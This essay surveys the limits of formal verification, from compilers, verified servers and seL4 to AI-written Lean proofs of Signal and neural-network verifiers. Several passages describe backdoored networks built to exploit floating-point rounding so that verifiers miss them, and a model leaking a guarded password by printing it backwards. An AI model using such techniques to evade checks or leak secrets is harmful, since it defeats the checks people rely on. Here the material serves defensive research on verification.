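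Fetzer replied that compilers, operating systems and hardware are physical things too. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. He denied having called verification useless. He criticized people who pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, a belief he said the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had encouraged.

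Peter Ladkin's 2019 mailing-list post *Fetzer* offers a five-line refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If everything satisfies the specification, a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, including a real program on real hardware. Verification is therefore possible in principle, which defeats the broadest version of Fetzer's claim, but only with a specification that nobody would want. Fetzer's point still applies to the gate, because a hardware fault can break a spending limit.

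In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) compares program verification to physics. Physicists prove theorems about mathematical models of planets and black holes, and then check the models' predictions. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

Fetzer's argument also applies to testing. A gate that blocked a million oversized payments yesterday might behave differently today, because it is a physical system. Paulson points out that tests of software are a particularly poor guide to untested cases. An experienced motorist can learn a lot from a short drive about how a car will handle a steep hill, but a computer that has worked well so far might fail disastrously when one small detail changes.

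The proof still shows that the gate enforces the limit if the processor and memory behave as described. Engineers can test that condition separately by running individual instructions on a real chip with millions of random inputs, comparing the results with the formal description, and measuring how often the memory loses a bit. The results are useful for every program verified against the same description, whereas a test of the gate is evidence only about the gate.

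### Random tests of compilers

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs without undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared their outputs. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly, and a majority vote identified which.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found in 11 compilers over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a comparison, so the compiled program treated 1 as greater than 255. The gate's decision depends on a single comparison, so a bug like this could disable the gate.

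One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's behaviour. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the C program. One bug made the compiled program evaluate −1 ≤ 1 as false.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction stores an offset in 16 bits, so the offset must be between −32,768 and 32,767. The description left out this restriction, and CompCert generated the instruction with an offset of −44,432. Its developers had assumed that the assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, would reject out-of-range offsets, and it rejected this one.

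Csmith found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler but none in CompCert's. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover some of the front end, including the conversions between number types that had caused trouble. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time searching for them.

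This is good evidence that the proofs prevented bugs, because the same tool tested verified and unverified compilers with the same kind of program. The evidence doesn't cover features that Csmith could not generate, such as floating-point numbers, strings and recursion. Yang and colleagues also never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. A company without a verified compiler could therefore compile the gate with two unrelated ordinary compilers and block any payment for which the two versions give different results.

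### Verified servers and a verified compression program

A server has much more contact with the outside world than a compiler does, because it constantly exchanges messages with other machines. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Such systems keep data consistent across several computers even when messages go missing. The team read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

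Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The team found no mistakes in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. They then built a testing toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code and could detect 13 of the bugs.

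In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes had an AI agent look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. Kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed another program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs. They ran lean-zip about 105 million times in 19 hours.

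Fuzzing revealed no memory errors in the verified code. This implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of such errors is below about 3 in 100 million for inputs like those the fuzzers produced. The figure doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker would choose inputs differently.

The fuzzers did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file can falsely list the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum then wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. An attacker can sometimes use an error like this to take control of a program. The error affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

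The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which the agents had proved no theorems about. That code used the size given in the file without checking it, so a file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The theorem about compression and decompression would have given little protection against malicious files even if it had covered the archive code. It applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and malicious files come from elsewhere.

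### seL4 and attacks through hardware

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their proof assumes. The original proof was about the kernel's C code, so it assumed a correct compiler. It also assumed that a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct, that the kernel started up correctly and managed the processor's caches properly, that the hardware worked, and that attached devices could not overwrite the kernel's memory. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed the need to trust the compiler for one ARM version by proving that the compiled kernel matched the C code.

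Klein told Paulson that the team still tests code whose correctness the proof assumes, unverified versions of the kernel, and the kernel's speed. The team also checks the specification by testing whether verified functions do what users expect.

The proof does not cover Spectre, a kind of attack that researchers announced in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and carries out instructions in advance. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can detect these traces by timing memory accesses and use them to work out secrets.

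Spectre doesn't make the gate approve a forbidden payment, because the processor throws away the effects of a wrong guess. The theorem about spending still applies to the gate's decisions. But if the gate's memory contains the company's card number, the agent might be able to use Spectre to read it and pay a shop directly. Similarly, seL4's proof that one program can't learn another's secrets doesn't cover leaks through timing.

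The proof assumes that a stored number stays the same until the gate changes it. An effect called Rowhammer can make that assumption false, even though every step of the proof is correct. Modern memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges in tightly packed rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row can change bits in neighbouring rows, and they produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program can thus change data that it has no permission to write. If the day's total is $900, changing one bit from 1 to 0 can turn it into $388. The gate would then approve another $612, bringing the real total to $1,512.

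Engineers can extend a model to include some of these effects. To prove that a program doesn't leak a secret through its timing, they compare two runs that differ only in the secret and show that an attacker would observe the same thing in both. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, by Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, develops a logic for such comparisons. Nasrabadi's (2025) method for verifying the machine code of cryptographic protocols accounts for leaks through the processor. Such a proof covers only the leaks that its model describes, and nobody had a model of Spectre before researchers discovered it. The remedies for Rowhammer are physical, such as memory that detects and corrects changed bits.

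### The Signal verification

In November 2026 a team at Google published a proof about the compiled code of Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to verify parts of libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol. The proof is the first to connect the security of a widely used cryptographic protocol to the unmodified code that people run.

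Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that five specialists directed the agents and the work took four weeks. AI models helped write the specifications, which people reviewed and approved. Other agents then searched for proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

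The program they verified is much smaller than the Signal app. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it is a small command-line program linked with libsignal. Antipov gives its size as 560 kilobytes, or about 140,000 instructions for a 64-bit ARM processor. For chats between two people, the proofs cover the exchange in which their devices first agree on a key and the mechanism that keeps replacing the key afterwards.

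The team proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. They also proved post-compromise security, which means that after a temporary break-in, new messages become secret again under certain conditions. Finally, they proved that messages are authentic.

Some of the proofs are symbolic. They treat encryption as a perfect lock that opens only with the right key, and show that no sequence of moves lets an attacker read a message. The computational proofs are more realistic, because they allow the attacker to run any efficient program. They limit the attacker's chance of success, assuming the underlying ciphers are hard to break. Rabin's theorem about factoring is conditional in the same way. The computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers, but a symbolic proof shows that the first exchange of keys stays secret from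 an attacker with a quantum computer.

VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what the team left out: group chats, the phone apps, accounts used on several devices, leaks through timing or power use, and key generation. If a phone's random numbers were predictable, an attacker could work out its keys without contradicting any of the theorems. Antipov mentions that an attacker can also get around the encryption by linking an outsider's device to someone's account. Like the purchasing agent's stored card number, this route avoids the verified code.

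The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of trusted Lean, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor's instructions. The proof is 250 times as long. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read the trusted part in about seven weeks but would need more than 30 years to read the proof. The trusted computing base also includes Lean's kernel, the processor and the assumptions about ciphers. It excludes the Rust compiler that produced the program, because any mistake the compiler made would be in the machine code the agents verified.

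A mistake in the trusted lines could still matter. At an invented error rate of one serious error per 100,000 lines, with errors occurring independently, the chance of at least one in 26,000 lines would be about 23 per cent. Trying to prove the theorems would have exposed some of these errors, but not a specification that gives the attacker too little power.

To check for this, the team made test copies of the program and put back two security bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago. One left the program holding an unsafe record of a conversation, and the other interfered with the check of a public key when two devices reconnected. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a *Wired* report that the test showed these versions could not be verified. For each bug, the agents proved that the program violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is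 a stronger result than failing to find a proof, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough.

The specification therefore rules out two real bugs, and the theorems they violate are not vacuous. But two bugs are a small sample, and the team already knew what they were when it chose them. Both violated symbolic theorems, so the test provides less evidence about the computational ones.

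The proof also applies only to one compiled version of the program. If Signal's developers change the code or use a new compiler, the machine code changes and someone has to repair the proof, although AI agents may be able to do this with little effort. Proofs about source code are easier to reuse. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean. Rust restricts how programs share memory, so the tool Aeneas can translate Rust programs into simple mathematical functions, but users must then trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

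Verifying machine code doesn't help users who run different machine code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Leip notes that these proofs cover the versions compiled for RISC-V processors, but most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM.

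### Where the faults were

The tests of CompCert, the three distributed systems and lean-zip found 26 faults whose location is known.

| System | Unverified code | Specification or system model | Runtime or verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| lean-zip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 5 | 3 |

None of these faults contradicts a theorem whose assumptions held. That is weak evidence that the proofs are valuable, because a sound checker guarantees it even when the theorems are trivial. The comparison with other compilers is more informative. Csmith found bugs in every other compiler it tested, in stages that do the same kind of work as CompCert's verified stages, so CompCert's theorems must exclude many mistakes that programmers make.

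More than two-thirds of the faults were in code that nobody had tried to verify. Developers can remove many of these by extending the proof, as CompCert's main developer did, and AI agents are making this much easier. Extending the proof helps less with faults in specifications. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, reports several defects that verification missed. One encoder was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and a key-derivation function passed every proof despite containing a transposition.

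The buyer of the purchasing agent should therefore look first at the code around the gate, especially the code that turns the bank's messages into numbers. If a European supplier quotes a price of "1.200", meaning twelve hundred, and that code reads it as 1.2, the verified gate will approve the payment.

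## What can be proved about a neural network

The purchasing agent's engineers verified the gate but proved nothing about the neural network that decides what to buy. Someone wrote each line of the gate for a purpose, and a proof can follow its logic. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody chose them individually. A training program adjusted them a little at a time until the network gave good answers on a set of examples. Engineers can verify the short program that does the multiplying, but this doesn't show that a self-driving car's network will notice a child in the road.

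Image-recognition networks also lack a specification. Proving that a network recognises pedestrians would mean showing that, for every possible image, it outputs "pedestrian" exactly when the image shows one. Stating this formally requires a definition of which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian, including one who is half hidden by a van or wearing a costume. Nobody has such a definition, and if engineers could write one as a program, they could use that program in the car and would hardly need the network.

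### Properties that researchers can state

The property researchers most often prove instead is local robustness, which means that no small change to one particular input alters the network's answer. For an image, "small" usually means that each pixel value may change by at most a fixed amount ε. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of such theorems. For a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, the task is to show that

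for every *x* in X, Φ(*x*) is not in S.

For robustness, X contains every image within ε of the original, and S contains every output that would put the image in a different class.

A robustness proof doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but it proves much less than the engineers wanted. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust. If a network fails to detect the pedestrian in the original image, a robustness proof shows only that it also fails in nearly identical images. The permitted changes are also tiny. In one common test on small colour photographs, each colour value may change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes many pixels by far more.

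Researchers can state more interesting properties when the inputs are a few physical quantities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and keep a drone stable. For example, the component's predicted lifetime must stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges.

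Another test in the competition avoids the missing definition by using a second network. This network, a generator, produces road images with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the first network estimates the distance from the image. The theorem states that the estimate is close to the chosen distance for every generator setting in a small range. This replaces "an image of a car 20 metres away" with "an image that the generator produces when the distance is set to 20", so the theorem doesn't cover fog if the generator never produces it.

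### Interval bound propagation on three neurons

Suppose a camera has only two pixels, with brightness *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a network with three neurons decides whether they show a pedestrian. The two hidden neurons each compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero. The third neuron combines their results:

*a* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
*b* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
*y* = *a* − *b* − 45

If *y* is positive, the network outputs the label "pedestrian". For an image with *x*₁ = 60 and *x*₂ = 40, *a* is 100 and *b* is 20, so *y* is 35 and the label is "pedestrian".

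Interval bound propagation checks whether this answer is robust by replacing each number with a range, so that one short calculation covers every permitted image. If each pixel may change by up to 5, *x*₁ lies between 55 and 65 and *x*₂ between 35 and 45. Then *a* lies between 55 + 35 = 90 and 65 + 45 = 110, and *b* between 55 − 45 = 10 and 65 − 35 = 30. Combining the lowest *a* with the highest *b* gives a lower bound on *y* of 90 − 30 − 45 = 15. This is positive, so no permitted change alters the answer.

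If each pixel may change by 10, *a* lies between 80 and 120 and *b* between 0 and 40. The lower bound on *y* is now 80 − 40 − 45 = −5, so the method can't determine whether the answer is robust, although it is. The bound is too low because the method treats *a* and *b* as independent, when both depend on the same pixels. The lowest *a* requires *x*₁ to be 50 and the highest *b* requires it to be 70, and no image has both values.

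| Permitted change | Range of *y* from interval bounds | True range of *y* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 to 55 | 25 to 45 | Proved |
| 10 | −5 to 75 | 15 to 55 | Cannot tell, although the answer is robust |
| 20 | −45 to 95 | −5 to 75 | Cannot tell, and the answer is not robust |

The range gets looser as the network gets deeper. In this network, each layer doubles the width of the range unless a neuron cuts off part of it at zero. Twenty such layers would make the range about a million times wider.

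Better methods pass formulas from layer to layer instead of ranges. When the permitted change is 10, neither hidden neuron's sum can be negative, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 45 = 2*x*₂ − 45, which gives the exact range of 15 to 55. If a neuron's sum could be either positive or negative, no single linear formula is exact. These methods then enclose the neuron's behaviour between straight lines, which makes the bounds loose again, though usually less loose than those from ranges alone.

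### Sound and complete verifiers

Like a proof checker, a verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim and complete if it proves every true one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions to classify the available tools. Interval bound propagation is sound in exact arithmetic but not complete, because it fails to prove the true claim in the second row of the table. A program that searches for counterexamples and reports "proved" when it finds none is complete but not sound, because it approves every robust network but also fragile ones whose weaknesses it fails to find.

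Verifiers can get both properties by splitting a hard problem into easier ones, a method called branch and bound. When the permitted change is 10, the verifier can treat values of *x*₁ from 50 to 60 separately from values from 60 to 70. The lower bound on *y* is then 80 − 30 − 45 = 5 in one half and 90 − 40 − 45 = 5 in the other, which proves the claim. When the permitted change is 20, the claim is false, so splitting can't prove it. A complete verifier would eventually find a counterexample, such as the image with *x*₁ = 60 and *x*₂ = 20, which gives *y* = −5.

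Verification can take a long time. Each neuron of this kind either passes its sum on or outputs zero, so the 300 neurons in one of the aircraft networks allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A good verifier rules out most of them in large groups, but the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network. One of the competition's tests turns logic puzzles into small networks, and a verifier that could always check those networks quickly could also solve the puzzles quickly.

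### What verifiers could do in 2026

The 2026 competition used 553 networks and 3,618 questions. For each question, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The results below are for the 3,373 questions in the main track. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that the organisers used as a baseline.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
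|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner settled 94 per cent of the questions. Vibecheck came second. An AI coding agent built it over two months, directed by two researchers.

A "proved" result here is weaker evidence than a proof in Lean, because these verifiers are large, unverified programs that don't pass each step to a small kernel for checking. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they mark a "proved" result as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The last column may therefore miss some errors. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and several research groups are working on this.

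The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights and classifies photographs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the same network as the largest a year earlier. Only 18 questions concern this network, and some of these allow just one pixel to change. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because the number of inputs that may vary also matters. One test uses networks with up to 68 million weights but lets only five inputs vary. The vision transformers, which are related to language models, have 3,072 inputs but at most 76,000 weights.

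Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 83.5 per cent of a set of 10,000 test photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, its answer is correct and α,β-CROWN can prove that no change of up to 2 steps out of 255 alters it. A wider version classifies 85.4 per cent correctly, but the share with a proof falls to 60.3 per cent, partly because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on 14 per cent of them. When a similar network has to withstand changes of 8 steps, its accuracy is 57.2 per cent and the share with a proof is 35.5 per cent.

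### Verified networks that fail when run

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 significant binary digits, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. It therefore calculates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ as 0 and (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 as 1, although both equal 1 in exact arithmetic. A neuron may add thousands of products, in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and even the number of images the computer processes at once.

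Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a robustness proof. They trained small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it. The worst image within the permitted distance was then almost on the boundary between two classes. They changed patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors caused the network to put it in the other class.

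They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of computing the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that changed the network's answer after MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. With the least accurate method, which programmers use because it is fast, they succeeded for half the images.

These failures occurred where the network was almost undecided. Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving robustness for slightly larger changes than needed, because nobody has shown how large the margin must be, and the designer of a malicious network can make the rounding errors as large as they like.

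MIPVerify also makes rounding errors of its own, because it passes its equations to an optimisation program that uses floating-point arithmetic. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited these errors by designing a network with a backdoor, a hidden part that changes the network's answers, and choosing weights that made the optimiser miss it. Szász and colleagues later tested other verifiers on the network. Those that missed the backdoor all used some form of optimisation, while tools that relied only on careful bound propagation detected it.

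Szász and colleagues then defeated those tools too. One of their backdoors uses a neuron that adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³. In that order, every step is exact and the result is 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³, it rounds away each 1 as it adds it, and the result is 0. The network behaves normally when the neuron gives 512 and misclassifies images when it gives 0. A proof about real numbers doesn't cover the harmful case, because the exact sum is always 512. Interval arithmetic can also miss the harmful case, because adding the numbers in the original order gives a range that contains only 512.

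All ten verifier set-ups tested missed this backdoor. It never became active in the eight computing environments tried, so it shows a theoretical gap more than a practical one. The set-ups also all missed another backdoor, which responds to the precision of the arithmetic. The network containing it recognised 98.11 per cent of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

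Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a neuron like this. The attack matters most to a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust and relies on a verifier to approve it. In networks trained in good faith, the known failures involve inputs that someone found by searching near a boundary.

One fix is to verify the network as the computer will run it, with the same precision, rounding and order of additions. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then reliable. But many systems change the order between runs, and the proof no longer applies if the company switches to another chip or library. If the order is unknown, the verifier must allow for every order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

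Engineers can also avoid rounding errors by restricting the network's numbers to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the computer can round every result back to the exact value. In the extreme case, each weight is either 1 or −1. The 2026 competition included three traffic-sign networks of roughly this kind. The one whose weights were all 1 or −1 recognised 81.5 per cent of German signs, and the best of the others, which kept a few ordinary weights, recognised 96.5 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the less accurate network also worked from smaller images.

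The competition's organisers changed their rules because of rounding. They used to accept counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when a fixed version of the software runs the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on that choice of software.

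### Compact proofs of accuracy

A robustness proof covers the inputs near one chosen input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The copies have about 8,300 weights each and an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

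The network has only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can find its exact accuracy by trying them all. This is a valid proof, but it is long, and the method would be infeasible for a larger network. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out how the network finds its answer, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies the one that gets the most.

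This explanation suggests which inputs a proof can skip. For instance, one proof shows that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers. Each proof has two parts: a general argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type, and a run of that program on the network's actual weights.

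| Method | Operations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also replace groups of cases with their worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than 5 percentage points. The next reduces the computation by a factor of only 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points. A bound of 95.3 per cent means that the network fails on at most 4.7 per cent of sequences, and *p* in the formula for P(F) is a figure of this kind. This figure applies when every sequence is equally likely, so the engineers would have to recalculate it for users who mostly enter large numbers.

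The obstacle to shorter proofs is noise. The explanation describes the main pattern in the weights but leaves out many small irregularities. If nobody knows how these combine, a proof must allow for the worst possible combination. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of size 0.001. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1, but the worst case is 10. In the transformer, the worst-case error from one such approximation was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was useless.

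Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of the worst case, but such an estimate would not be a proof.

Later work has extended the method to somewhat harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related operations from group theory. It identifies having to write each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger networks, and explores building proofs from a crosscoder, a separately trained model that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same effort.

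*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiers to find a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole over a range of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), this approach and compact proofs still work only on small models. AI agents that can write millions of lines of Lean may soon remove the need to write proofs by hand, but the problem of noise would remain if no short explanation exists.

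### What remains unproved about language models

The competition includes a language test, but it verifies only a small classifier with about 4,000 weights, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier is used to detect, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each such question, the researchers generated variations with typing errors or different wording and computed the smallest box that contained all their lists of numbers. The verifiers must then prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

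*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The method checks whether the model's next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. When each number could change by up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. Changes that small probably can't turn one text into another, so the result does not show that rephrasing a question would leave the answer unchanged.

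These certificates also fall short of proof. With the method's safety multiplier at a lower setting, it certified some predictions that were not stable. Raising the multiplier to 2 eliminated these errors in all 450 cases tested, but cut the share certified from 54 to 40 per cent. These cases came from 150 samples, and finding no errors in 150 independent samples is compatible with an error rate of up to 2 per cent. GPT-3, released in 2020, is about 1,400 times larger than this version of GPT-2.

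Nobody appears to have proved, for any large language model in general use, that it will never help someone build a weapon, that it gives truthful answers, or that no secret phrase changes its behaviour. Proving the first two would require formal definitions of "help" and "truthful", which faster verifiers would not supply and which raise the same difficulties as defining harm.

Other claims are easy to state but hard to prove because they cover so many inputs. Suppose a company puts a password in its model's instructions and wants a proof that no message makes the model print it. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token messages, and a proof of robustness around one message covers almost none of them. The company could instead put a small verified program after the model to block any reply that contains the password. It would be easy to prove that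 no such reply gets through, but the model could still reveal the password by printing it backwards.

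## How errors in a model of the environment reach the conclusion

A proof that covers a program's machine code and every weight of its neural network still depends on a world model, which describes the system's environment. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that this dependence limits every proof of a program's correctness. His main example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The designers had not foreseen that the rising moon would reflect the station's radar signals.

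Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes air bases waiting for a red alert with their bombers ready on the runways. The officers in charge had reason to doubt the warning because the station was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The system did not have this information. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the officers took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false.

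Smith points out that programmers start from a model of the problem and write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A proof of correctness therefore shows that the program and the specification agree, but not that the model matches the world, and Smith knew of no theory that could show that. He wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency" instead of "correctness" when describing such proofs. A proof about the 1960 warning program would probably not have revealed that its model left out the moon, because nothing in the model would have prompted anyone to think of it. A simulation would not have helped either, since its programmers would have used the same model.

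Smith argued that even careful people build flawed models, because they can't reason about anything without leaving most of it out and can't always tell what is safe to omit. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal, so they often miss bicycles. Smith once saw a light turn green for the cross traffic when a tractor was only halfway across the junction, because the system allowed too little time for such a slow vehicle.

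Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied that leaving out details need not distort what remains. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores their colour and taste, but the count is still exactly right. A scale model of an aircraft, by contrast, is a separate object that may behave differently from the original. Ladkin concluded that engineers can prove that some systems meet their requirements, and that the interesting question is which ones.

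The purchasing agent involves both kinds of model. Adding up dollar amounts is as reliable as counting oranges. But the assumption that the bank charges what it quotes is a prediction about how an organisation will behave, and it could be wrong in the same way as the radar designers' assumptions.

### How small errors add up

The earlier calculation of the agent's risk treated each assumption as either true or false. That doesn't work well for a world model, because hardly any model of a bank, a road or a patient is exactly right. A buyer who required the model to be exact would have to put the chance that the assumption is false close to 100 per cent, and the proof would then give almost no evidence that the agent is safe. A more useful question is how wrong the model is and how much that could change the conclusion.

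Suppose the system acts in a series of steps. At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state of the world, which may differ from the true probability. The total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the bank always quotes the right price under the model, but the real bank quotes too low a price for one payment in 100,000, the distance is 10⁻⁵. Let ε be an upper limit on this distance at every step, whatever has happened before.

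Now imagine the model and the world running side by side from the same starting state. Their probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can match up their random events in such a way that both move to the same next state with at least that probability. If they are still together, the same is true of the following step. After *H* steps, they have stayed together throughout with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. While they stay together, either both fail or neither does, so their probabilities of failure can differ only because of the cases in which they part:

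|P(F in the world) − P(F in the model)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ *H*ε.

The last step adds up the chances of parting at each step, just as the earlier bound added up the doubts about each assumption. If the engineers have proved that the probability of failure in the model is at most *p*, then

P(F) ≤ *p* + *H*ε.

Suppose a proof gives a bound of 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 payments, and the model is off by at most 10⁻⁵ per payment. The bound for the real system is then 0.000001 + 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.010001, or about 1 per cent. That is about 10,000 times the proved bound, and almost all of it comes from the model's errors, so a better theorem would hardly lower it.

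Keeping the total down to 2 × 10⁻⁶ would require a model that is off by no more than 10⁻⁹ per payment. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence, even for a single kind of error, would take about three billion payments in which that error never occurred. Faster systems get through their steps sooner. A self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes.

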